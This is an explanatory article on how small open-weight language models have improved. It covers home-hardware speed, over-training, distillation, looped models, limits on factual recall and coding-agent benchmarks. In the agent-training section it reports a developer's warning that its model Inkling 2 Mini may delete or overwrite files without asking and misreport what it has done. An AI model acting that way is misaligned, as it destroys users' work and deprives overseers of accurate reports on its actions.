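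Speed constrains home users more than these scores suggest. In *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now*, Couch (2026) ran a Gemma 4 model on a MacBook with 48 GB of memory. The model wrote 53 tokens a second, slightly more than the roughly 44 that Artificial Analysis had measured for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Anthropic's servers. It took about seven seconds to read a 5,000-token prompt before its first answer, but once the laptop had stored the results, the wait fell to about 20 milliseconds.

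On Lever's own machine, the larger Qwen3.8 27B took 13 minutes to produce its first token with a longer text of 55,000 tokens, about a fifth of the maximum context, and then wrote 11 tokens a second. The machine read only about 70 tokens a second, a tenth of the speed that Couch measured. An agent can avoid repeating most of this wait if its software keeps the stored results, but it has to start again whenever the software discards them or changes the beginning of the transcript.

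Generating text is slow too. According to Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.8 27B needs about half an hour for an average task in version 5 of the index, assuming a hosted server that produces 64 tokens a second. At 11 tokens a second, the same amount of text would take nearly three hours, not counting the time to read the input. Better hardware reduces the delay considerably. An NVIDIA RTX Spark laptop running the same model took 18.7 minutes to complete a set of agent tasks that Artificial Analysis designed for local machines.

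A user who can't wait that long can turn reasoning off, but loses roughly one generation of progress. On the August version of the index, Qwen3.8 27B scored 35 without reasoning, slightly below the 38 that Qubrid AI reports for Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, Qwen3.8 27B scored 262 without reasoning and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 261 with it. Alibaba released the two generations four months apart.

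## Training experiments that show where the gains come from

Developers usually change several things between one generation of small models and the next, so scores alone can't show what caused a gain. In a training experiment, a team can test the effect of one change by training two models that differ only in that respect. Most of these experiments use models of a few billion parameters or fewer to keep costs down, so the results may not carry over fully to a 27B model.

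### More text per parameter

In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. A larger model learns more from each token, but every token costs more to process, so a fixed budget pays for less text. DeepMind found that a ratio of about 20 gives the lowest loss. By the formula for training compute given earlier, the best size for a budget of C operations is

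$$N=\sqrt{\frac{C}{6\times 20}}$$

Training the 8B version of Llama 3 took 7.2 × 10²³ operations. For that much computation, the formula gives a model with 77 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Meta instead trained a model about a tenth of that size on ten times as much text.

Researchers call this over-training, but it is wasteful only if training is the main cost. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues point out in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) that running a model typically costs much more than training it. An over-trained small model can therefore be cheaper over its lifetime, and it fits on a home computer. The table's figures come from Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, except the ratio for Llama 3 8B, which is calculated from its 15 trillion training tokens.

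| Model | Released | Training tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (70B) | Mar 2022 | 20 |
| Llama 1 65B | Feb 2023 | 22 |
| Llama 2 7B | Jul 2023 | 286 |
| Llama 3 8B | Apr 2024 | about 1,900 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Sep 2024 | 554 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | Jul 2025 | 438 |

In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had roughly 400 tokens per active parameter, about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Part of this growth comes from the move to mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per parameter when all its parameters are counted, and a home computer running the model has to store all of them.

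Each increase in training text helps less than the one before. In *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) fitted the loss formula to ordinary models and got an exponent of 0.267 for the amount of text. With that exponent, ten times as much text removes 46% of the part of the loss that more text can reduce. The next tenfold increase removes 46% of what remains, so it lowers the loss only about half as much. Google DeepMind's Gemma team raised this problem in *Gemma 2* (2024), noting that developers needed up to 15 trillion tokens to improve the best small models by less than one or two percent.

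The supply of text also limits over-training. If the ratio of training tokens to parameters grew 3.1-fold a year for two more years from 400, a dense 30B model would need about 115 trillion tokens. The Chinese company JD.com used 20 trillion for a model with fewer than 50 billion parameters, according to *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026). Developers can get more from the text they have by training on it several times or by having a model rephrase it. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) cites research showing benefits from both. An 8B model would need only 31 trillion tokens at the same ratio, so developers can increase the ratio further at that size before they run out of text. But the part of the loss that more text can't reduce is larger in smaller models.

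### Selected and synthetic text

Microsoft trained the first Phi model, described in its 2023 paper *Textbooks Are All You Need*, on web pages selected for their educational value and on explanations and exercises written by a larger model.

A comparison of two models from April 2024 suggests that the approach worked, at least for exams. Phi-3 Medium has 14 billion parameters and trained on 4.8 trillion tokens, according to the *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026). Its training took about 4.0 × 10²³ operations, a little over half as many as Llama 3 8B's, but it scored 54% on MMLU-Pro to Llama's 41%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text quality, because Phi-3 Medium is also closer to the Chinchilla ratio, which by itself makes better use of training compute.

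Some of the Phi models' gains may be specific to exams, since training on textbook exercises gives a model a lot of practice at answering short, self-contained questions. Phi-4's modest rating from human voters suggests this, as do the earlier models' weaker results on newly written arithmetic problems.

Synthetic text also passes on some of what the larger model has learned. Developers need only that model's output, so they can easily use another company's model. Thinking Machines trained its first Inkling model from scratch but used data generated by other open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

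### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Distillation in the stricter sense uses the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. The student learns to reduce the divergence between the teacher's probabilities and its own:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_T\,\|\,P_S)=\sum_x P_T(x\mid c)\,\ln\frac{P_T(x\mid c)}{P_S(x\mid c)}$$

Here c is the text so far, x is a possible next token, and P_T and P_S are the probabilities from the teacher and the student. Suppose the text reads "She drove to work in her new", and the next word in the training data is "car".

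| Next word | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| truck | 25% | 20% | 2% |
| van | 14% | 15% | 3% |
| banana | 1% | 5% | 35% |
| Loss from the correct word alone | | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Divergence from the teacher | | 0.03 | 0.81 |

Ordinary training scores only the probability of "car", so the two students get the same loss. Distillation also penalizes student B for giving "banana" too high a probability. To learn this from text alone, a student would need many similar sentences with different endings.

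The Gemma team isolated the effect of a teacher by training a 2B model twice on 500 billion tokens, once without a teacher and once with a 7B teacher. The model averaged 60.3 on three benchmarks without the teacher and 67.7 with it. The team also trained smaller models and measured their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between (lower is better). A teacher reduced perplexity from 23 to 21 at 200 million parameters, from 19 to 17 at 400 million and from 17 to 15 at 1 billion. The 400-million-parameter model with a teacher therefore matched the 1-billion-parameter model without one.

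These experiments held the text constant but not the computation. Training a 2B student takes about 12 billion operations per token, and getting the 7B teacher's probabilities takes another 14 billion. Distillation therefore took more than twice as much compute as training the student without a teacher, not counting the compute used to train the teacher itself.

### When a teacher helps

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, studied this trade-off with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They fitted the following formula for the student's loss:

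$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S the student's size, D_S the number of tokens it trains on, and L̃_S the loss it would reach on the same amount of text without a teacher. The remaining letters are constants. The expression after L_T is the amount by which the student's loss exceeds the teacher's. This excess shrinks if the student is larger or trains on more text, but it grows as the teacher improves. Beyond some point a better teacher makes the student worse, which researchers call the capacity gap.

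By this formula, distillation beats ordinary training only if the teacher already exists or has another use, and only up to a certain amount of text or compute, which is greater for larger students. Given enough text, ordinary training always catches up, so a teacher gets a small model to the limit set by its size sooner but does not raise that limit.

It is unclear whether today's small models are trained for long enough that ordinary training would catch up with distillation. The experiments used at most 512 billion tokens, while Google distilled Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion. The experiments also measured loss on ordinary text, so a teacher might still help with particular skills.

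He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, found that the benefit of distillation depends on the skill. They distilled models of 1 to 13 billion parameters into students of 1 billion. Students that started from scratch could improve in both reasoning and factual recall. Students that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens improved in reasoning but learned facts more slowly than they would have without a teacher.

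He and colleagues trace this to the teacher's uncertainty. A teacher predicts the steps of a calculation with confidence, but often spreads probability over many names or dates. After the first 4 trillion tokens, the students had learned 67% of the facts the teacher was most certain of and 5% of those it was least certain of, so the teacher provided little guidance on most of the facts still to learn. Most of the disadvantage disappeared when the teacher was used only for tokens it predicted with confidence. With a 7B teacher, the student's reasoning score was 71% higher than with ordinary training, and its factual recall only one percentage point lower.

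### Cutting down a larger model

A developer can also start the student from a pruned larger model and then use distillation to recover the performance lost in pruning, as Meta did for Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared the 1B model with TinyLlama, which has a similar size and the same architecture but was trained without a teacher. The two did equally well on a probe of their internal states. The probe is a narrow measure and weak evidence about benchmark scores, but the result suggests that a large teacher doesn't improve everything.

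Thinking Machines pruned Inkling 2 Mini by keeping only the 128 most-used of the 384 experts in each layer, according to IT之家's *TML 发布循环 Transformer 模型 Inkling 2 Mini，多项表现在 100B 以内领先* (2026).

Pruning and distillation both depend on better large models being trained. If progress at the frontier stopped, small models could keep catching up for a while, but they would have no new, better teachers. Because of the capacity gap between teacher and student, a developer may also need a series of intermediate teachers, or a larger student, to benefit from the strongest models.

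### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, without a teacher. The model writes several answers to a task, a program scores them, and training makes the tokens in the better answers more likely. This works best when software can check the result, as with math problems with exact answers or code that must pass tests.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns only if it sometimes succeeds. If it solves a problem 10% of the time, eight attempts have a 57% chance of including at least one success. If it solves the problem 0.1% of the time, that chance is under 1%, and when all eight attempts fail there is nothing to reinforce. Developers therefore normally apply reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned from worked solutions.

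Reinforcement learning gives a sparse training signal, because an answer of 10,000 tokens may get a single mark of right or wrong. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher gives its probabilities for every token, so the student gets feedback on each one (*VIBE RESEARCH*). This is more efficient than reinforcement learning when a good teacher exists, but the student mostly learns to imitate. With reinforcement learning, a model can surpass any available teacher as long as a program can recognize a better answer.

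Developers combine reinforcement learning with other training, so its contribution is hard to measure. JD.com, for example, used worked examples and comparisons of better and worse answers before applying reinforcement learning. The skills that benefit are easier to identify. VibeThinker-3B rivaled far larger models in mathematics and coding but not on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond. Rewarding correct answers can teach a model to check its work, but not a fact that it never produces.

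Training a model to reason usually also makes its answers longer. Gains from this training are reaching their limits on home computers, where an average task can already take hours if the machine is slow.

### Running the same layers more than once

Inkling 2 Mini, the looped model from Thinking Machines, stores 24 layers. The first six and last six run once per token, and the middle 12 run three times, for a total of 48 layer runs, according to kv.by's *Компания Thinking Machines Lab выпустила ИИ-модель Inkling 2 Mini*. The repeats increase the computation per token by about 59%.

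Schwethelm and colleagues measured what a repeat is worth by training 116 models that ran their middle layers one, two, four or eight times. They expressed the result as effective parameters:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=N_{\text{once}}+r^{0.46}N_{\text{rec}}$$

Here N_once is the number of parameters that run once, N_rec is the number that repeat, and r is the number of passes. With four passes, the repeated layers count as 1.9 times their actual size. A looped model with 410 million parameters performed like an ordinary one with 580 million but took as much compute to train as one with a billion. Looping thus raised capability per parameter by about 40% but lowered capability per unit of training compute. The exponent on r also depends on the design, rising to 0.65 when the team gave the model a second path for passing information between loops.

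The gain from extra passes seems to have a limit. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) fitted several formulas to models with up to eight passes and used them to predict the loss at 16. The formula in which the gain levels off was more than three times as accurate as one in which it keeps growing slowly. Adding experts raised the limit, perhaps because the router can choose different ones on each pass.

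Chen and colleagues, who work at Meta, also compared a looped model with an ordinary one more than twice its size, using the same training compute for both:

| Test | 2.9B, one pass | 1.3B, four passes |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (reasoning puzzles) | 29.8 | 31.5 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| MMLU (academic exams) | 46.9 | 42.2 |
| TriviaQA (recall of facts) | 39.8 | 27.1 |
| Average of 14 benchmarks | 50.2 | 46.7 |

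The smaller model kept up in reasoning but fell far behind in recalling facts. It also needed about 1.5 times as much computation per token. A fifth pass raised its average by only 0.2 points.

Some tasks may benefit from more passes. According to *20 ГБ и ноутбук*, Thinking Machines tested a research version of Inkling on a sequence of logical operations, and it kept improving up to ten passes, though it was trained with at most five. Extra depth is particularly useful for such a task because it needs many steps in a fixed order. But Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent effect on reasoning in their much smaller models.

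Looping is most useful when memory is very limited. For one fixed training budget, Chen and colleagues' formula predicts that two passes work best if the weights must fit in 3 GB, while a larger model with more experts and no loop works best with 10 GB. That makes looping more promising for phones than for desktop PCs with a high-memory graphics card.

### Training for work with tools

Most of these methods affect agents only indirectly. Extra web text, textbook exercises and distillation on ordinary documents teach a model to predict text, but few documents record every command somebody typed, what went wrong and how they fixed it. So developers who want a small agent have to create such records, called tool-use traces, or let the model practice using tools.

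Meta trained Muse Glimmer in phases, according to DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer*. In the first, Meta distilled the model from a larger one, Muse Spark. The second added longer texts with more detailed reasoning, many of them about agent work. The last combined worked examples, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning, and included agent tasks.

A student model trained on a teacher's traces sees only the situations that a competent teacher gets into. In long tasks, the student's own small errors add up and can lead to situations the traces don't cover. On-policy distillation and reinforcement learning both train the student to recover from its errors, which practice on quiz questions does not. In on-policy distillation, the student makes its own mistakes and the teacher shows what to do next. Reinforcement learning also lets the student reach such situations, and it rewards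 attempts that recover from them.

The benchmark scores fit this distinction but don't prove it. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B are almost equally good at science questions but not at using a command line. Looping is harder to classify because it helps with reasoning, which an agent needs, but doesn't add knowledge of how tools behave.

Training on agent tasks can continue as long as developers can build new practice environments and check the results automatically. This is easy for a program that must pass tests, but much harder for a project that lasts weeks or a rule such as not deleting files the user still needs. Thinking Machines warns that Inkling 2 Mini may delete or overwrite files without asking, misreport what it has done, and get stuck in loops, especially when debugging code.

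## Factual knowledge, which has not become more compact

Several of the training methods above improved a small model's reasoning but not its memory for facts. Looped models fell far behind on trivia questions, and distillation late in training slowed the learning of facts. The general reason may be that a model that has learned how addition works can find sums it has never seen, but no rule gives the year in which a particular university opened. The model has to store that fact in its parameters.

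A fact such as a founding year takes a minimum number of bits to store. In an example from *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li's 2026 study of factual recall, the year could be any of about 500, so specifying it takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Better training methods can't reduce that number unless other stored facts give a clue to the year.

### How much a parameter can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage capacity with invented people. They gave each person a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, so that a model could learn these details only by memorizing them. With 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 fields and 263 employers, one person's details amount to

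$$\log_2(67{,}200\times 200\times 300\times 100\times 263)\approx 46.6\text{ bits}$$

plus a few more for the name. The researchers trained small models from scratch on up to 20 million such biographies. From how accurately each model reproduced the details, they calculated the least information it must have stored.

Once a model had met each fact 1,000 times, it held about 2 bits per parameter, whatever its size or shape. After 100 encounters it held about 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, the capacity of a 7B model is

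$$7\times10^9\times 2=14\times10^9\text{ bits}=1.75\text{ GB}$$

which is an eighth of the space that its weights take up at 16 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less knowledge than this.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained GPT-style models of different sizes on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, and enlarged the dataset until the amount memorized stopped rising. At that rate, a 7B model could hold about 3.15 GB. A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only about 0.8 bits per parameter, in very small models, the smallest of which held about 4,900 bits. The number of bits per parameter evidently depends on the data and the model, but capacity grew roughly in proportion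 to the number of parameters in all three studies.

Compressing a model can reduce the amount of factual knowledge it holds. In Allen-Zhu and Li's tests, storing the parameters in 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but storing them in 4 bits cut it from 2 bits of knowledge per parameter to 0.7. At those rates, a 27B model at 4 bits would hold 18.9 billion bits of facts, while a 13.5B model at 8 bits would hold 27 billion in the same 13.5 GB of memory. Someone who wanted to fit the most facts on a graphics card might therefore do better with the smaller model. However, Allen-Zhu and Li tried only one compression method, on models trained on little besides these facts, and an ordinary model with spare capacity might lose less.

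### A test of obscure facts

Bojie Li, chief scientist at Pine AI and not the Li of the biography experiments, tested whether real models now store more facts for their size. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Li sorted them using six "landmark" models, from one with half a billion parameters up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went into the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, and questions that none of the six answered correctly went into tier 7. A model's score is the average of its accuracies in the seven tiers.

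| Tier | Example | Mistral 7B (2023) | Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | Kimi K2.5 (1,000B, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | 93% | 98% | 99% |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 88% | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | 45% | 68% | 99% |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | 19% | 28% | 97% |
| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, Maine | 7% | 8% | 92% |
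| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | 4% | 5% | 21% |
| 7 | Where the river Bolshaya Khopa ends | 7% | 6% | 12% |

Across 93 open-weight models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added 15.9 points to the score. Size alone explained 91% of the variation in scores. Sturgeon and Chan reanalyzed the first version of the study and found much the same slope among models of up to 30 billion parameters, the range that matters for home computers.

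For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number of active parameters (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Sturgeon and Chan agree with this conclusion but note that the gap is partly an artifact of the narrow range of active counts. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments also support it, since their models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters at a time but lost only about a quarter of their storage capacity. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, with 3 billion active parameters, scored 54.8% on Li's test, slightly more than the dense Qwen3.5-27B (51.8%). On a home computer, such a model runs faster without losing stored facts, if the whole model fits in memory.

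To look for progress over time, Li took 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+\beta_1\log_{10}N+\beta_2 t$$

where N is the number of parameters and t the release date in months. With size alone in the formula, β₁ is 0.1494, so a tenfold increase in size adds about 15 points. If capability per parameter doubled every 3.5 months, as the densing law holds for other benchmarks, 3.5 months of progress would add as much as doubling the model's size. A doubling is log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301 of a tenfold increase, so the expected gain per month is

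$$\beta_2=\frac{0.1494\times\log_{10}2}{3.5}\approx 0.01285$$

or about 15 points a year. The measured gain was 0.0013 a month, a tenth of the predicted 0.0129, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033.

That interval rules out the densing law for these questions, but it is consistent with slow progress. Its upper end corresponds to a doubling about every 13 months, and the central estimate corresponds to a doubling about every 33 months. When Li left out the six models with fewer than a billion parameters, the estimate rose to 0.0020 a month (a doubling every 22 months), which was just short of statistical significance.

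Between Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 4 31B, the score on the GPQA Diamond exam rose from 36% to 84.3%, while the score on Li's test rose only from 42.8% to 47.0%. Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, scored 43.8% on the same test, and Qwen3.5-9B, released two years later, scored 44.1%.

### Reasons to doubt the flat trend

Li is the study's only author, and an AI agent wrote the code and the paper and ran the experiments. Some of the errors that Sturgeon and Chan found reflect this. They flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including one about which country Cape Simpson is in. The only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have capes of that name. They also found that the code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, but the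 time trend stayed within 0.004 a month of zero in every version they tried. Li has since removed 89 doubtful questions and simplified the scoring.

The flat trend is unlikely to result from newer models declining to answer more often. The current scoring gives no credit for "I don't know", so such a change could hide a gain in knowledge. But the first version deducted a point for each wrong answer, which favors models that decline rather than guess, and its trend was also flat, at −0.0010 a month.

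The choice of questions is a more serious limitation. Every question in the top three tiers comes either from Wikidata, a public database of facts, or from records of computer science researchers. Small models answer so few of these that nearly half the test is of little use for measuring them. Li also dropped questions that a smaller landmark model answered and a larger one missed, which makes the link between size and score look tighter than it would without the filter. In tier 3, where small models have room to improve, Qwen3.5-9B beat Mistral 7B by 23 points. But Llama 3 8B had already reached 61% in 2024, and some of the remaining gain probably comes from Qwen's larger size and its reasoning mode. Across 30 pairs of models, reasoning raised the overall score by 2.3 points on average and helped most in tiers 3 and 4.

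Sturgeon and Chan's objection that the densing law was never about obscure facts limits what the study refutes, but other benchmarks suggest that the type of question does matter. Li repeated the analysis with scores that developers had published:

| Test | Models | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 points |
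| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 points |

OpenAI created SimpleQA, so the flat trend on it can't come from how Li chose questions, although the trend is based on only ten models. Small models have improved faster on tests that depend more on working out the answer.

It's less clear that storage limits are the cause. If a 7B model has room for all of Wikipedia, it shouldn't miss most tier 4 questions. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest that the contents of the training text matter more than the limit. When they mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, and each useful fact appeared 100 times in training, the model stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. With 1,000 appearances, the loss shrank to a factor of 1.3. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page as coming from Wikipedia, reduced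 the 20-fold loss to twofold. The flat trend shows that developers hadn't fit many more useful facts into small models by mid-2026, but they may still be able to.

### A 13B ceiling that 9B models have passed

In *Prescriptive Scaling* (February 2026), Zhang and colleagues also concluded that knowledge depends on size. They modeled how the best attainable score, which only 2% of models exceed, varies with size and release date. For a 13B model at the end of the period their data covers, they estimated a score of 0.94 on the hardest MATH problems but only 0.52 on MMLU-Pro.

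Yet Qwen reported 82.5% on MMLU-Pro for its 9B model in March 2026, and even the 4B version scored 79.1%. The results probably conflict mainly because the models were tested differently. Zhang and colleagues followed the Hugging Face leaderboard's procedure, which lets a model write out its solution to a MATH problem. But on MMLU-Pro, the leaderboard's software only checks which listed option has the highest probability before the model writes anything. Qwen's figures are for models that reason at length before answering. Turning reasoning on raised Qwen3-1.7B's MMLU-Pro score by 16 points.

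The 0.52 is therefore a rough measure of what a 13B model can answer immediately, not a limit on what it can answer after reasoning. It also isn't stable, since the same fitted model gives 0.15 at the start of the data. The estimated effect of size, measured on an S-shaped scale, was greater for MATH (0.76) than for MMLU-Pro (0.47), although Zhang and colleagues take the results as evidence that larger models keep an advantage in knowledge but not in mathematics. Small models looked almost as good as large ones on MATH partly because both were close to full marks. Li's test is better evidence that factual knowledge depends on size, because long reasoning does little to improve a model's answers on it.

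### Looking facts up

An agent's model doesn't have to store every fact in its parameters, because the agent can search for them. In retrieval, search software finds passages that match a query and adds them to the model's context, where the model reads the answer. The facts are stored on disk, where space is cheap, instead of in the graphics card's memory. English Wikipedia had about 4.5 billion words in early 2024, or 27 GB of plain text at six bytes a word. Almost any laptop has room for that on its disk, even if its graphics card can hold only a 7B model.

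Li cites a 2023 study by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval succeeded on less popular facts that language models failed to recall. Today's small models are better than those of 2023 at using tools and reading passages, so they should benefit at least as much. Li's own study doesn't measure this benefit, because it tested only what models could recall without searching. Its questions would suit retrieval well, though, because nearly all of them name the person, place or institution they ask about. Those names can serve as search terms, so the obscure facts that take up the most parameters are often the easiest to look up.

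Before it can look anything up, an agent has to recognize that it doesn't know the answer. Many small models are bad at this. The table gives results for tier 4, with the share of questions that each model declined worked out from the other two columns. (The shares are approximate because some answers earned half marks.)

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 12% | 62% |
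| Qwen3-8B | 25% | 62% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28% | 63% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34% | 59% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 13% | 41% |

Llama 3.1 8B answered about as many questions correctly as the two Qwen models but gave a fifth as many wrong answers. Small models therefore don't have to guess, and developers could probably train them not to. Until they do, an agent built on one of the newer models may act on incorrect information from the model when it could have checked. The agent's software can reduce this risk by requiring a search before certain steps, but only for steps that someone anticipated.

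An agent also needs enough background knowledge to know what to search for. If a program stops with an error message, the agent can search for that message, but if the program merely runs slowly, the agent has to know the likely causes before it can look for a remedy. It also has to judge whether a page applies to its situation, as with the three Cape Simpsons.

Small models probably have much of this background knowledge. Li found that models recall a fact more reliably the more often it appears on web pages. They recognized computer scientists who were linked to a very popular software tool or had a Wikipedia page at least 86% of the time, compared with 34% for others with similar numbers of citations. Tutorials and forums often repeat the basics of common software, so even a small model has probably stored them. It is more likely to lack details of rare programs and of versions released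 after its training, but the documentation for these is often installed on the same machine.

A larger model that has memorized the command can use it without reading that documentation, which saves time on home hardware. At the speed Lever measured, a page of 5,000 tokens would take more than a minute to read, and the text would then take up room in the agent's context.

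## Small models on long tasks with tools

A coding agent reads files, edits them, runs tests and responds to the results. According to *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026), a single task on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, can easily take more than 100 steps. A small model could do well on single questions and still fail at tasks this long.

### How errors add up

If each step succeeds with probability p and the agent never repairs a mistake, it completes n steps with probability

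$$P=p^n$$

This is the formula behind the earlier example of a 100-step task. It also gives the number of steps that an agent can complete half the time:

$$n_{50}=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent and any error fails the task, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. An improvement of less than one point on single questions can therefore make an agent capable of tasks ten times as long. Long tasks can reveal progress that would not show up on a quiz where models already score near the maximum.

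Most agents can repair some of their mistakes. If an agent notices and fixes a share r of them, the probability becomes

$$P=\big(1-(1-p)(1-r)\big)^n$$

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes completes a 100-step task about 90% of the time, as often as an agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes and fixes none. How many mistakes an agent can fix depends on the task. A coding agent usually finds out about a mistake when a test fails, but an agent that copies the wrong date into a form may never find out. Some mistakes can't be fixed even when the agent notices them, such as deleting a file that has no backup. Repairs also use time and context, which are scarce on a home computer.

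### Growth on software issues

On SWE-bench Verified, small models have improved almost as fast as frontier models. The table compares each small model with a leading closed model of its time. The scores for small models come from their developers, from Mavrin, from the leaderboard CodeSOTA (*SWE-bench Verified Agentic*) and from the testing company Vals AI (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Most scores for closed models come from Kaliaperumal's *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026).

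| Small model | Released | Score (%) | Run by, harness | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 1.1 (24B) | Jul 2025 | 53.6 | CodeSOTA's listing, harness not given | Claude Opus 4, 72.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Aug 2025 | 60.7 | OpenAI, own harness | GPT-5, 74.9 |
| Devstral Small 2 (24B) | Dec 2025 | 68.0 | Mistral, own harness | Claude Opus 4.5, 76.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Feb 2026 | 72.4 | Alibaba | Claude Opus 4.6, 78.2 |
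| Qwen3.6-27B | Apr 2026 | 77.2 | Alibaba, own harness | GPT-5.5, 85.1 |
| Muse Glimmer (30B) | Aug 2026 | 76.0 | Meta | Claude Opus 5, 97.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Aug 2026 | 86.0 | Vals AI, mini-SWE-agent | Claude Opus 5, 97.0 |

When scores approach 100%, odds (the number of issues solved for each one not solved) measure growth better than percentages. The odds for the best small model rose from 1.2 to 6.1 in 13 months, a rate of about 4.7-fold a year. Kaliaperumal's fit for leading models since October 2024 gives 5.8-fold a year.

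There is much less evidence for models under 10 billion parameters. Clauday's *LoopCoder-v2* reports a score of 64.4% for a 7B coding model from mid-2026, higher than the 24B Devstral Small 1.1 scored a year earlier. The model runs its layers twice. With only one pass, it scored 43.0%, and three or more passes made it worse. This result from one specialized model doesn't show that 7B models in general have reached this level.

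### What the harness adds

The growth rates above mix results from different harnesses, and changing the harness can change a score almost as much as a year of progress does. Mistral reported 68.0% for Devstral Small 2, but the model scored 56.4% on the benchmark's public leaderboard, which uses an open-source harness. For the larger gpt-oss-120B, the published score was 62.4% and the leaderboard score was 26%.

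Mavrin found part of the reason in the logs of the gpt-oss-120B run. The model had called a file-editing tool, apply_patch, 860 times even though the harness didn't provide it, apparently because it had been trained with that tool. When Mavrin gave gpt-oss-20B the tools it tended to call and the message format it was trained on, it scored 60.4%, almost exactly OpenAI's figure. That score is somewhat inflated, because Mavrin restarted attempts that ran out of context until the model reached an answer.

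On Qwen's Hugging Face page, the independent researcher mrguo6221 reported an even larger effect. Qwen3.6-27B scored 67.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that offers only a command line, and 88.0% with a much more elaborate one. Retries and a few corrections to the test environment raised that to 90.0%. Part of the software is closed-source, so outsiders can't fully check how it works. The system also used 12 modified graphics cards, far more than a household machine would have.

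Developers' comparisons of rival models need the same caution. Hugging Face lists Gemma 4 31B at 66.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but Vaughan (2026) lists it at 52.0% in *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B*.

Vals AI avoids most of this problem by running nearly every model with mini-SWE-agent. In its results, Qwen3.6 27B scored 70.0%, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out about seven months earlier. Qwen3.8 27B scored 86.0%, passing GPT-5.5 (82.6%) less than four months after that model's release.

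Vals AI also divides the issues by how long they should take a person:

| Model | Under 15 min (194 issues) | 15 min to 1 hour (261) | 1 to 4 hours (42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 81% | 68% | 33% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 90% | 86% | 69% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 92% | 87% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 97% | 90% |

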